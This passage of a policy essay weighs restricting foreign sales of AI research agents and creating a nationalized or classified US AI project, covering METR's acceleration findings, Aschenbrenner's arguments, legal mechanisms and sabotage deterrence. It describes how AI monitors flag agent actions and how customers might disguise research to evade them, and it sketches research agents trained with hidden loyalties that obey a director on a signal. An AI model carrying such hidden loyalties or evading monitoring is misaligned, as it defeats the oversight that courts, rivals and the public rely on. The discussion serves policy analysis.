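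Public benchmarks are easier to check but less informative. One of them, CORE-Bench, gives a model the code and data from a published paper and tests whether it can reproduce the results. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI systems' scores rose from about 20 percent in 2024 to near-perfect fifteen months later. Reproducing a result with supplied code is a useful research skill, but it is very different from deciding which experiment to run. Anthropic itself says that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development.

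The evidence for the first premise is fairly good, but it comes mainly from one company. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, says that knowledge of the subject depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release. A government that wanted to restrict sales on this basis would probably need its own way to get the data.

### Whether the gains compound

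The gains from using AI in research compound only if faster research produces better agents, which then make research faster again. A one-time doubling of a company's research speed would not compound. Each new improvement also tends to be harder to find than the last, which works against compounding.

Recent evidence is consistent with compounding. METR found that AI's contribution to Anthropic's acceleration had grown over time, and staff reported about twice the productivity gain from the newest internal model as they had from Mythos 5 a few months earlier. But this evidence covers only about a year at one company, and a one-time improvement that took a year to spread through the company might look much the same.

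METR saw no evidence of significant obstacles that might stop the acceleration within the next 12 months, such as a lack of computing power, data or new ideas for training methods. But it has little confidence in this conclusion, because its understanding of the obstacles changed several times during the assessment. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi complains that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, the part that would help outsiders most here.

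Anthropic's researchers use AI mainly as an assistant, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarizes METR as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training alone. This reliance on people limits how quickly gains can compound, since better agents don't give a company more good researchers to direct them, but gains can still compound. In May, METR criticized Anthropic for overlooking how much AI might speed up research before it could automate all of it.

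Ramez Naam, a technology writer, doubted that progress had accelerated as much as Anthropic's figures suggested. His analysis concerned Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected partners in April. According to *Over eight months of progress in two*, an article on the model's apparent jump in ability, Naam found a smaller improvement when he adjusted its score to match public results. The article does not verify his calculation, which he reportedly did with the help of Anthropic's Claude Opus, but it adds two reasons for caution. Anthropic may tune its models to do well on the benchmarks it uses internally. Mythos Preview may also have been unusually large, in which case progress could slow again once computing power returned to its usual growth.

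METR's assessment is stronger evidence against the second of these doubts than the first. METR had access to compute records and results from three models that finished training between July and October, and it found faster growth that compute did not explain. But its main index was Anthropic's own, so tuning for the benchmarks could have inflated the result. Outsiders had some reason to be skeptical before November, because the public models alone can look like a single jump at Mythos followed by ordinary progress. thezvi notes that the estimate rose from about 1.7 to about 1.9 when METR included the newest internal models.

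Even close observers have found this acceleration hard to predict. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected it to be substantial, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. thezvi says that a simple extrapolation of the trend leads to AI that improves itself without human help in less than a year, which seems too confident given how short the trend is. The early evidence makes compounding plausible, but nobody has measured it well enough to say how much more harm a sale would do in the second or third year than in the first.

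### What refusal would deny and what it would cost

A refusal to sell has to stop buyers who are willing to lie. Amodei argues that smugglers can't supply China with enough chips for the most powerful AI, because it is possible to hide $1 billion of trade but hard to hide $100 billion. This reasoning applies only partly to hosted agents, because opening a small account takes little more than a false name or a cooperative company in another country. A large research program is much harder to disguise. Anthropic runs about 30,000 agents at a time on its most-used internal platform. A shell company in Singapore would need an enormous contract to do the same, and the developer could reasonably ask what it was for. Refusal would therefore probably work better against a full research program than against a team that needs a few agents for small experiments.

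A developer that sells agents abroad but forbids using them for AI research has to inspect what the agents do. Anthropic already monitors its own agents. It says that an automated monitor checks every action before the agent takes it, and that in August the monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review, but people read only about 50 of them. These systems are designed to detect dangerous behavior, which is probably easier to recognize than a forbidden research topic. A customer could also split its AI research into programming tasks that look ordinary.

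Foreign companies may also get the capability without buying it. They can build their own agents, perhaps helped by training on a model's answers, or they can steal the weights. Aschenbrenner argues that private companies could not protect weights from a determined Chinese effort without government help. If he is right, refusing sales while security stays weak would lose paying customers and do little to prevent theft by the Chinese government. He is more hopeful about protecting research methods. Perhaps only dozens of people need to know the details of any one breakthrough, and companies could vet and monitor them closely, much as some trading firms protect strategies that an employee could reveal in an hour's conversation.

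If only one developer refuses to sell research agents abroad, customers can buy from its competitors. Anthropic says similarly that if one company alone paused AI development, the pause would only change who was ahead. Aschenbrenner argues that a company loses by accepting security measures that slow its research by 10 percent, even though the country would gain if every company accepted them. Likewise, a developer that refuses to sell loses the revenue, while the whole country shares any gain in security. If the argument's other premises are right, this is a good reason to have a government rule instead of relying on each developer's restraint.

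The effect of revenue is harder to estimate. Amodei writes that companies spend whatever they save through greater efficiency on training smarter models, and that only their financial resources limit this. This suggests income from foreign customers speeds up research at home. But hosted agents also occupy chips. If the developer has too few chips, an agent working for a customer in Brazil can't work on the developer's next model, at least until the revenue has paid for more chips. In a shortage, sales might slow American research for a year before speeding it up.

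Selling research agents abroad gives the United States influence mainly because customers find it hard to change suppliers. Changing is probably harder for hospitals and battery companies than for AI developers, which are likely to use a foreign agent partly to build its replacement. So a refusal limited to AI research would give up less influence than its critics might fear, if the agents' developers could enforce it.

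### What developers already keep back

None of the American controls described so far applies specifically to research agents. An agent that is excellent at AI research can fall outside all of them if its weights stay in the United States and the government has not sent a letter about it.

Developers have also set their own limits, mostly by location and ownership. In July 2024 OpenAI began blocking use of its programming interface from China and other countries it does not support. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its regional restrictions to companies anywhere that are more than half owned by companies based in an unsupported region, such as China. It said, among other reasons, that such companies could use its models to advance their own AI development, which is close to the second premise. Both developers' standard terms have also restricted using their services to build competing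 models.

These limits are narrower than a refusal to sell abroad, and they depend on the developers' commercial interests. A French or Brazilian AI company can still be a customer. If it uses an agent to improve its own training methods, it may be breaking its contract, but so may an American startup that does the same. The developer can also overlook the breach or change the terms, which it could not do with an export rule.

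In practice, developers also hold back their best agents and use them before anyone else can. Anthropic had not released the models behind the acceleration that METR measured. It also withholds some knowledge. McCandlish defended the redactions in METR's report, saying that the information was commercially sensitive and that publishing it could have shown others how to go faster. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

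Such a delay may be a reasonable compromise. In the toy model, suppose the home country sells only older agents, which raise the rival's speed to 1.3 instead of 1.6. The home country's lead after a year is then 1.2 before counting any revenue. If the revenue adds 0.3 to its own speed, the lead is 1.5, the same as if it refused to sell to a rival that had no agents. The length of the delay would be crucial, because six-month-old agents may still be very useful to a company that has none. Each developer now chooses that length for itself, mainly for commercial reasons.

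## Proposals for a nationalized or classified AI project

Advocates of a state project want the government, rather than each developer, to decide how long the best research agents stay in-house. They also want it to take enough control over advanced AI development to enforce that decision. Some want a secret military program that absorbs the leading laboratories. Others want public ownership, so that citizens share the profits and have some say in how companies use AI.

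### The case for putting the government in charge

Aschenbrenner made the best-known case for a state project in June 2024, in *IV. The Project*, another chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He presents it mainly as a forecast that officials will take charge, probably by 2027 or 2028, once they see that superintelligence (AI much smarter than humans) would be a decisive weapon. He also thinks they would be right to do so, for reasons that don't depend on those dates.

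Aschenbrenner considers the threat of Chinese espionage almost enough to justify a government AI project by itself. A company can pay for better locks and software, but it can't read intercepted messages about the next attempt to steal its weights, search intelligence files for a job applicant's foreign contacts, or post soldiers around a data center. Under his proposal, core researchers would work in a SCIF, a facility the government protects against eavesdropping, and accept extreme vetting, constant monitoring and limits on their freedom to leave.

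According to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which examines how to set up and secure such a project, the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI lab. Outsiders can't easily check this claim, but the security argument holds even if most labs are safe, because the labs know many of the same methods and a spy could steal those from the least secure lab.

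Aschenbrenner also asks who should command such a weapon. If superintelligence is as powerful as he expects, a chief executive who controlled it could overthrow the government without his employees' cooperation, because AI would have replaced most of them. The United States keeps nuclear weapons under one chain of command, restrained by courts, laws and officers who refuse illegal orders, rather than letting companies have their own to limit the government's power. These institutions have lasted for centuries, while the special arrangements for governing AI labs "collapsed the first time they were tested". He is presumably thinking of November 2023, when OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and had to take him back within days.

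This argument is hard to answer if advanced AI is comparable to nuclear missiles, as he believes, since hardly anyone would let a company own those. It is much weaker if AI turns out to be more like electricity, which every army needs and no single owner controls.

A merged project could also slow down without being overtaken. Suppose the leading American developer is three months ahead of its closest American competitor and 12 months ahead of China, and its safety tests give worrying results. If it delays its next training run by six months, it falls behind the American competitor, which may be less careful. A project that included both companies could take the six months and still be ahead of China. Aschenbrenner calls this spending some of the lead, and he doubts that regulators could manage it, because he expects the situation to change every week. The argument assumes that the people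 in charge would want to slow down. He admits that he isn't confident a government project would make such decisions competently, only that startups would do worse.

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, issued 32 recommendations. In the first, it asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as AI at least as good as humans at every kind of mental work, according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology. The Commission proposed multiyear contracts for leading AI, cloud and data center companies, and a top priority rating from the Pentagon so that suppliers would fill the program's orders before others. Despite the name, it did not propose that the government own the companies or the weights. It also wanted a program for "racing to" AGI, which fits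 badly with Aschenbrenner's hope of using a lead to slow down.

Some advocates on the left also favor public ownership because they distrust the current owners. The national security journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, calls advanced AI a weapon of mass destruction and argues that a few very rich men shouldn't have it. He writes that people outside the labs can't tell whether the companies are building something that could cause human extinction or exaggerating its power to attract investors. Public ownership would presumably let officials find out, though outside audits might do that with much less upheaval.

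Aschenbrenner's forecast has been only moderately accurate so far. He expected Washington to be somber around 2026 or 2027, with officials frightened by what AI could do. The June 2026 order to Anthropic shows that officials will act suddenly when a model worries them. But President Trump has repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. Nobody has merged the labs either, though Aschenbrenner's forecast runs to 2028.

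### What a Manhattan Project would cost today

Advocates say only a state can gather enough computing power. The US government had to pay for the atomic bomb in the 1940s because no company would have, but AI companies have already raised a great deal of money on their own.

Aschenbrenner calculates that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program each cost 0.4 percent of US gross domestic product (GDP) in their most expensive years. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* puts this at about $100 billion a year today, roughly the yearly investment committed to Stargate, a data center venture by OpenAI and its partners. The $100 billion figure assumes a GDP of $25 trillion, but US GDP is now above $30 trillion, so the same share would be at least $120 billion. Stargate's backers announced $500 billion over four years, an average of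 $125 billion a year. If they spend it all, one private venture will match the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP for four years in a row.

The comparison depends heavily on whether spending is adjusted for inflation or measured as a share of GDP. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion through 1945. Consumer prices have risen roughly eighteenfold since then, so that is about $36 billion in today's money, and Stargate would cost about 14 times as much. Adjusting for inflation better shows what the money could buy, but share of GDP is a better measure of national effort because the economy of the 1940s was much smaller.

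A program on the scale of the Manhattan Project would add little to what companies already spend. Aschenbrenner envisions a much larger one, with Congress appropriating trillions of dollars for chips and power. One trillion dollars a year would be about 3 percent of GDP, close to the entire defense budget. The New Atlantis estimates that AI investment could probably grow another tenfold, but doesn't assume the government would have to provide the money.

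The government could more plausibly help by combining chips that companies already have. If three developers with equal computing power merged, they could train a model with three times the computation available to each alone. They would also stop duplicating one another's experiments. This gain would be considerable, but smaller than the tenfold or greater advantage that Aschenbrenner thinks good secrets could eventually provide. He might reply that the state is needed both to combine the chips and to protect the secrets.

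### From contracts to an international project

A state project could leave the developers largely as they are or replace them altogether. The table lists the main forms in order of how much control the government takes. Advocates leave many details open, so several entries are inferences from the legal powers the government would use.

| Form | Who holds the weights | Who may use the research agents | What may be published | Legal power |
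|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearances and contracts | The developer, with copies at government sites if a contract provides for them | The developer and its customers; cleared staff for secret work | Anything outside the classified contracts | Contracts and ordinary classification |
| Pre-release government access | The developer | The same people as before, perhaps after a delay | Whatever the developer chooses | Voluntary agreement |
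| Compulsory orders | The developer | The government first, then other customers | Whatever the developer chooses | Defense Production Act |
| Equity stakes | The developer | Whoever the board allows | Whatever the board allows | Agreement, or a new law if the transfer is mandatory |
| Merged consortium | A joint venture under government security | Cleared researchers and officials | What government reviewers approve | Contracts, antitrust protection and money from Congress |
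| Full ownership | The government | Whoever the government chooses | What the government releases | A new law, normally with compensation |
| International project | A joint body or the partner governments | Cleared staff from member countries | What the members agree to release | An international agreement, and laws that allow members to share secrets |

The mildest proposed form, a government contract with a developer, already exists. In January 2025, OpenAI agreed to put one of its models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Such a contract can put weights inside a government facility and require security clearances for the people who work with them there, but it doesn't stop the developer from selling access to the same model abroad.

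Pre-release access lets officials test a model without owning it. The voluntary framework that followed the June 2 order requires confidentiality, cybersecurity and protection against insiders, according to *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026). These requirements presumably apply to the government's testers, because they protect the secrets of developers who grant early access. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the order as an important step (Fortune, 2026), but companies have less reason to welcome more intrusive forms of government involvement.

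The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the government require companies to fill its orders before others if those orders are necessary for national defense. The government could use this power to obtain chips for a state project, or to demand thousands of hosted research agents while ordinary customers waited. The Act also lets officials demand information from companies, and the Biden administration used this power in 2023 to make developers report large training runs.

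But the Commerce Department's regulations normally let a supplier reject a priority order for something it doesn't supply, or for something it produces only for its own use and for which it has filled no orders in the past two years. A developer could therefore try to refuse an order for weights it has never sold, or for agents it uses only internally. Commerce can direct the developer to accept the order, and the developer could then challenge that direction in court. So the Act works best for products already on the market, which may not include the agents that matter most to a state project. The Act also doesn't let officials classify a company's research.

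**Equity stakes.** Since June 2026, politicians of both parties have discussed giving the public shares in AI companies. Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill that would transfer half the stock of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and other leading companies to a public fund. The government would get voting shares and as many board seats as the other owners, according to PYMNTS's *Bernie Sanders Prepping Bill To Give the Public 50% Stakes*. Trump called a public stake "very interesting", and officials had already held preliminary talks with companies about voluntary transfers, according to Mike Dolan's Reuters column *Automatic for the people?*. Altman later suggested that the leading companies each give 5 percent to US sovereign funds, according to a Financial Times report cited in Moon (2026), *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*.

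Government directors with half the board seats could block a sale of research agents abroad, but they couldn't make the company do something the other directors opposed. A 5 percent stake would give the government almost no control, but it would give it a financial interest in foreign sales. Dolan notes that the government's 10 percent stake in the chipmaker Intel grew from $10 billion to $50 billion in less than a year. A government that hopes for similar profits from AI might be more reluctant to forbid sales than one with no stake.

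Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, argues that the nationalization of AI has already begun, counting public stakes, subsidies, government purchases, export controls and security vetoes as forms of it. He is right that governments can gain a lot of influence without a formal takeover, but his definition is too broad to determine who controls the capability. For example, India may take a small stake in Sarvam AI in return for public support, and Sarvam could still keep its weights and choose its customers.

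Aschenbrenner considers a merged consortium the most likely form for the project. Cloud companies, AI labs and the government would set up a joint venture, perhaps through defense contracts, and the labs would agree to merge "more-or-less 'voluntarily'". A few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site. He compares the arrangement to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing, which can sell stealth fighters only to the government but develops civilian jets freely. Companies could likewise sell civilian uses of superintelligence once the most dangerous period had passed. A Brazilian battery laboratory might then get a hosted model again, but Aschenbrenner doesn't say how long it would have to wait.

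Antitrust law would normally make it hard for the leading labs to combine. The Defense Production Act partly solves this problem by giving companies a legal defense against antitrust claims when they cooperate under a government-approved agreement for national defense. Congress would have to provide funding on the scale Aschenbrenner expects. He also wants Congress to act as a check on the project, and suggests that the Senate confirm the project's senior officials. During World War II, most members of Congress, and even the vice president, did not know about the Manhattan Project.

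**Full ownership.** Ackerman wants the government to take the companies and pay their owners nothing, using the Defense Production Act as the "lever". The Act is much too weak for this. The original 1950 version allowed the President to requisition some property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953. The Supreme Court ruled in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952) that President Truman couldn't seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress, even during the Korean War. A takeover would therefore almost certainly need a new law. The owners would also have a strong claim to be paid, because the Fifth Amendment requires just compensation when the government takes private property. A reader pointed out to Ackerman that France paid huge sums when it nationalized companies in the 1980s.

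Aschenbrenner wants democratic allies to join the project, including Britain, for Google DeepMind, and Japan and South Korea, for their place in the chip supply chain. His model is the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Britain and the United States agreed to pool their work on the atomic bomb and not to use the bomb against each other, or against anyone else without mutual consent. Other countries would get peaceful benefits if they gave up their own superintelligence projects and accepted limits on dangerous uses. They would probably receive finished research or restricted models rather than agents capable of AI research, because a country with such agents could use them to start its own project.

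The nuclear precedent is less encouraging after 1945. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 restricted sharing nuclear information with all foreign countries, including Britain. Britain built its own bomb and tested it in 1952, but close cooperation resumed only in 1958. A partner in an AI project would want protection against a similar reversal, perhaps by keeping a copy of the weights on its own territory.

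### Secret from the moment of discovery

Ordinary classification couldn't keep most private AI research secret. Executive Order 13526, issued in 2009, allows officials to classify information only if the government owns it, controls it, produced it, or commissioned it, and if they judge that disclosure could damage national security. Officials normally can't use the order to classify a training method that a developer discovers with its own money and computers. A state project would make much more information eligible for classification because the government would pay for the research or control it.

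In the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, Congress created a category called restricted data, which covered all data about making or using atomic weapons, producing the nuclear material for them, or using that material to generate power. Everything in the category was secret unless the new Atomic Energy Commission decided that it could be published without harm. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because it is secret as soon as it exists, without anyone having to examine and classify it.

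Suppose that in 1947 a physicist at a private university worked out a new way to produce bomb material, without government money or access to secret files. Read literally, the Act made her notes restricted data as soon as she wrote them. Giving them to a colleague could be a crime if she had reason to believe that this would harm the United States or help another country. Disclosing them with intent to injure the United States could carry the death penalty.

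The Act combined secrecy with public ownership. It made the government the owner of all bomb material and nearly every plant that could produce it, and it barred patents on inventions useful only for atomic weapons or for making their material. Aschenbrenner points out that private nuclear power later flourished, but companies could not own reactors until Congress loosened the law in 1954, eight years after the Act passed.

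Congress kept the restricted data category in 1954, and it remains law. Its constitutionality is uncertain. In 1979 the government sued to stop *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. The writer had relied on unclassified sources and interviews. A federal judge temporarily blocked publication, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information, so no higher court decided whether officials can use the law to make a private citizen's own work secret.

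The existing law doesn't cover AI weights or training methods in general, but it could cover particular outputs. If a model produced part of a bomb design, that part would probably be restricted data even though no one with a clearance had contributed to it. To protect AI research itself, Congress would have to create a similar category, defined, for example, as "all data concerning the training of models that use more than 10^26 operations".

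A law classifying data about AI models would be easiest to apply to weights, because the developer of a closed model knows where the copies are and can list everyone with access. Congress could let the developer keep selling hosted access under a permit, much as the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let companies run reactors. But the model's answers to users are also data about the model in a broad sense, so the definition would have to exclude them, or every chatbot conversation might be classified.

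Training methods would be much harder to keep secret. By 1946 the government had already kept its nuclear work secret for several years, and most of the people who understood it had worked for the project. Today thousands of people at competing companies know how to train advanced models, and many of them are foreign citizens. Universities and open-model developers, including Chinese ones, publish much of the basic knowledge. A born-secret law might protect the next important discovery, but it couldn't make earlier ones secret again. A researcher outside the project could also break the law without knowing that the government considered her result important.

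Congress could also require secrecy for certain discoveries rather than for the AI that produced them. Cryptography is an obvious candidate, because a new way to break widely used codes could expose banks and armies at once. In December 2026, according to CNA, the White House said that recent cryptographic discoveries by AI companies posed no "immediate and widespread threat". A narrow law could require companies to report any discovery that posed such a threat and keep it secret while others repaired their systems. That would address one of the main reasons for secrecy without classifying all advanced AI.

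The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 already lets the government order an inventor to keep a patent application secret if publication might harm national security. Orders last a year, and officials can renew them. An inventor who obeys can ask for compensation, and one who publishes anyway can go to prison. The Act leaves a large gap, however, because a developer usually has no reason to apply for a patent that would eventually reveal a valuable training method to competitors. If the developer keeps the method to itself, officials have nothing to review under the Act. The Act also can't stop the developer from using the method to train models that it sells abroad.

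Critics of the comparison with atomic weapons include Gibbons (2026), who argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are steering AI policy in the wrong direction. For secrecy, the main difference is probably that the wartime government owned the discovery before it wrote the law, whereas with AI it would have to write the law while private companies own the discovery and sell products based on it.

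### What the government has actually created

The Genesis Mission is one of three recent federal initiatives that resemble parts of a state AI project. President Trump launched it on November 24, 2025, with an executive order that compares its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's. The order directs the Department of Energy to connect its supercomputers, scientific data and AI models in a single platform. Scientists will use the platform to train models for fields such as fusion, materials and biotechnology, and to build agents that test hypotheses and automate parts of research.

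The Genesis Mission develops research agents inside the government, mainly for science in general. A battery researcher at a national laboratory could use one to choose the next experiment. The order doesn't transfer any company's weights to the government or stop the company from selling its own agents. Under the order, the department is to work with private partners and set rules for who owns the results and how to protect trade secrets. In December 2025 the department announced agreements with 24 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The order creates no new category of secret information, but the platform has to follow existing classification rules, so some of the work may be secret, especially at laboratories that design nuclear weapons.

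The White House accord of September 29, 2026 gives the government even less. The six companies promised to monitor their own models, hire auditors, and set up independent board committees to oversee the controls, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). The committees are supposed to review compliance by January 31, 2027. The companies choose their own auditors, keep their weights, and can still sell research agents abroad within existing law. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reports that the White House was considering making the framework binding. Even a binding version would regulate the companies' internal controls without taking over their research.

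Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on October 4, 2026. The Force is a committee that coordinates policy, although its name and its leader, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, suggest a secret program. Its other leaders run the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's technology research and the government's personnel office. They answer to Trump and his chief of staff, and have 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and what role the government should play, according to Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move*. The Force won't be an AI research laboratory, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* The announcement gives it no authority over weights, and its work on AI incidents is meant to rely on powers that agencies already have, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026).

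An executive order signed on the same day as the accord also calls for a proposed federal definition of super intelligence. The definition wouldn't make anything secret, but it could become important later because a law that nationalized or classified advanced AI would have to specify which systems it covered.

The Justice Department added its own task force in November. According to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), it will coordinate investigations and prosecutions involving AI, recommend priorities, act as the department's main contact with the Force and advise on new laws. One of its aims is to stop foreign governments from misusing American AI. Prosecutors might deter an employee in California from selling weights, but they can do much less about an intelligence officer in Beijing. Deterring such sales would address a small part of Aschenbrenner's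 security argument without a state project.

None of these initiatives nationalizes a company or classifies private AI research. The first formal opportunity to propose something stronger is the Force's report, due around February 1, 2027. The politics are unpromising for now. *Sanders follows Trump toward government stakes in private firms* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that senators from both parties disliked Sanders's plan, even though it would leave half of each company in private hands. Republican Ron Johnson didn't want the government involved in the private sector at all, and Democrat John Fetterman said the plan sounded "communist". A merged military project might appeal to some of the same senators if they saw it as defense spending, especially after a serious theft or attack.

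## The case against a single state project

Some opponents of a state project agree with Aschenbrenner that superintelligence could upset the balance of power between nations. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) concludes from this that an American Manhattan Project for AI would be dangerous, because rivals would detect it and try to stop it. Other opponents worry more about who would command the project, or doubt that it would get results faster than AI companies.

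### How a bid for dominance invites sabotage

The argument starts with rival governments' fears. The only country with superintelligence could develop weapons much faster than any other, perhaps including defenses that made other countries' nuclear missiles useless. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, point out that American promises to use superintelligence peacefully would not reassure Russia. Rivals would also suffer if the Americans lost control of their AI, so they would have a reason to stop the project even if they believed the promises.

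Rival states would also have the means to sabotage such a project. Data centers for advanced AI are too large and hot to hide easily underground, security at most labs is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A rival could start by secretly sabotaging training runs, then move on to open cyberattacks and strikes on data centers, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI.

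Hendrycks and his coauthors want to use this vulnerability as a deterrent, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Each power would leave its AI projects open enough for rivals to watch and disrupt, and would warn others which projects it would sabotage. Their main example of such a project is a huge fleet of AIs that designs the next generation of AI without human help. METR judged in November that Anthropic was not doing this, since its researchers still used AI mainly as an assistant. Over time, agreed inspections would replace some of the spying.

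This argument applies to any bid for dominance, whether or not the government owns the labs. A private company that fully automated its research would cross the same line, and Hendrycks and Khoja say that most leading companies plan to do so. But a state project would make it much harder for diplomats to claim that the work is commercial. It might also put the researchers in more danger. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) asks whether AI companies and scientists become lawful targets in a war if their AI supports the fighting. They are more likely to be lawful targets if they work for a secret military program.

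In response, Aschenbrenner proposes guarding the project better and offering peaceful benefits to countries that give up their own projects. The offer might satisfy Brazil, but China would have to accept permanent military inferiority in exchange for medicines and cheap energy. Hendrycks and his coauthors expect a great power to resist that outcome.

### Whether the threat would deter anyone

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a simple model to explain why nuclear deterrence may not carry over to AI. In a nuclear standoff, a first strike pays only if the prize is worth at least

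V* = (I + (1 − π)D) ÷ π,

where I is the cost of the attempt, D is the damage from retaliation, and π is the chance of destroying the enemy's arsenal before it can retaliate. If I is 10 and D is 1,000, the prize has to be worth about 122 when the strike has a 90 percent chance of success, and 9,100 when it has a 10 percent chance. Well-protected missiles therefore keep the peace. In the model's AI race, the winner dominates everyone, so the loser can't retaliate. A country that holds back also suffers the full damage if the winner loses control of its AI, so fear of a catastrophe gives it much less reason to wait.

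Hendrycks and Khoja reply to such comparisons that MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation, because the rival attacks before the project is finished. That is a fair answer, but the rival then has to notice the danger in time and the sabotage has to work.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favors stopping the development of superintelligence, doubts that sabotage would do more than delay a project. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) notes that developers watch training runs closely and can restore an earlier saved version if something damages the model. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. In tabletop exercises, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both sides continued, but more slowly. Games are weak evidence, but they at least show that players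 don't assume sabotage ends a project.

Mazarr, of the policy research organization RAND, argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. This argument is weaker for a project that gathers its key researchers and chips at a few sites.

It may be even harder to notice the danger in time. Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that nuclear attacks are unmistakable, while AI development can approach a forbidden capability in many small steps. Even METR, with access to Anthropic's internal data, could not say with confidence what might slow the company's progress. Chinese intelligence would have to make similar judgments from outside. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that the proposal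 underestimates this difficulty. MIRI adds that the plan is circular, because states are supposed to win inspections by threatening sabotage but can't tell when to carry out the threat without inspections.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a vague threat can still deter. American generals have suggested that they might respond to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no enemy has tested that threshold. But Wildeford and Delaney use a similar American threat, from the 2018 nuclear posture review, to show why China might not dare to sabotage an American AI project, so if vague threats work, they also protect the country making the bid for dominance.

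Another problem, according to Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, is that a country threatened with an attack on its project may as well carry on, because it would lose roughly as much by halting the project as it would in the attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that even a determined country would have to spend time and money protecting its project, and would reveal its intentions by refusing inspections.

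Wildeford and Delaney give the best answer for advocates of a state project. The United States could threaten massive retaliation for any sabotage, harden its data centers, and make it hard for rivals to tell how advanced its AI is or where to strike. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than a version of MAIM without agreed limits, and it would keep a decisive American victory possible.

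*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects become very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, a rival that still wants to stop them will have only missile strikes left. Aschenbrenner's guarded sites might therefore keep out spies but make war more likely.

These criticisms make the case for MAIM as a stable system look weak. The warning about provocation holds up better, because it requires only that a frightened government might try something, even if it would probably fail.

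### One body in command of the research agents

The coup that Aschenbrenner fears from the head of an AI company could also come from a president, or from the official who runs the project. An officer can refuse an illegal order, but a government that relies on AI agents for research, intelligence and cyber operations depends on far fewer officers.

Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) that the main reason not to merge the labs is the concentration of power. Its later work on AI-enabled coups describes how a small group might seize power using AI that is openly loyal to one leader, AI with hidden loyalties, or exclusive access to the most capable systems.

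The director of a state project might want the next generation of research agents to secretly obey him. He could have a few trusted engineers, or the current agents, train the new model to behave normally until he gives a signal. If several companies were building similar AI, people at a rival company would know how to look for such a trick, would gain from exposing it, and would have AI nearly as good as his to help them. In a single project, almost everyone with the skill to find it would work for the director.

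Competition also forces companies to sell access to their best agents, because a developer that keeps them in-house for too long loses customers to one that doesn't. Outsiders therefore eventually get something close to the best AI. A state project would not face this pressure, so it could keep its strongest agents to itself for years and leave courts, journalists and opposition parties with much weaker tools.

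The government would also lose some of its own independence. Forethought observes that several companies would have to share the president's attention, while a single project could become closely tied to him. Prosecutors and members of Congress could still investigate, but they would probably depend on the project's experts to tell them what its agents can do. An employee who objected to the director's plan could resign, but could no longer take a similar job at a competitor.

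Advocates can reply that good design would replace some of these checks. Forethought suggests letting many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell access to them. The law could also forbid the project from lobbying or investing in media companies, and require it to publish its risk assessments. But a state project would not need sales to survive, as a company does, so it would keep selling only as long as the policy lasted. Forethought doubts that any plan proposed so far would restrain a project that had already become extremely powerful.

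Advocates of a state project also reply that private owners are worse. Ackerman, in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, mocks the casualty threshold in Anthropic's draft bill as permission for an AI model to kill or seriously injure up to 50 people. The bill leaves other laws against such harm in place, but Ackerman is right that the company is proposing the limits on its own conduct.

Having several projects also creates a risk, since each is another chance for somebody to build AI that nobody can control. Forethought takes this seriously but puts the probability of doom from misaligned AI below 10 percent, lower than many people in the field do. Someone who thinks it is 50 percent has much more reason to accept concentrated power if that would make AI safer.

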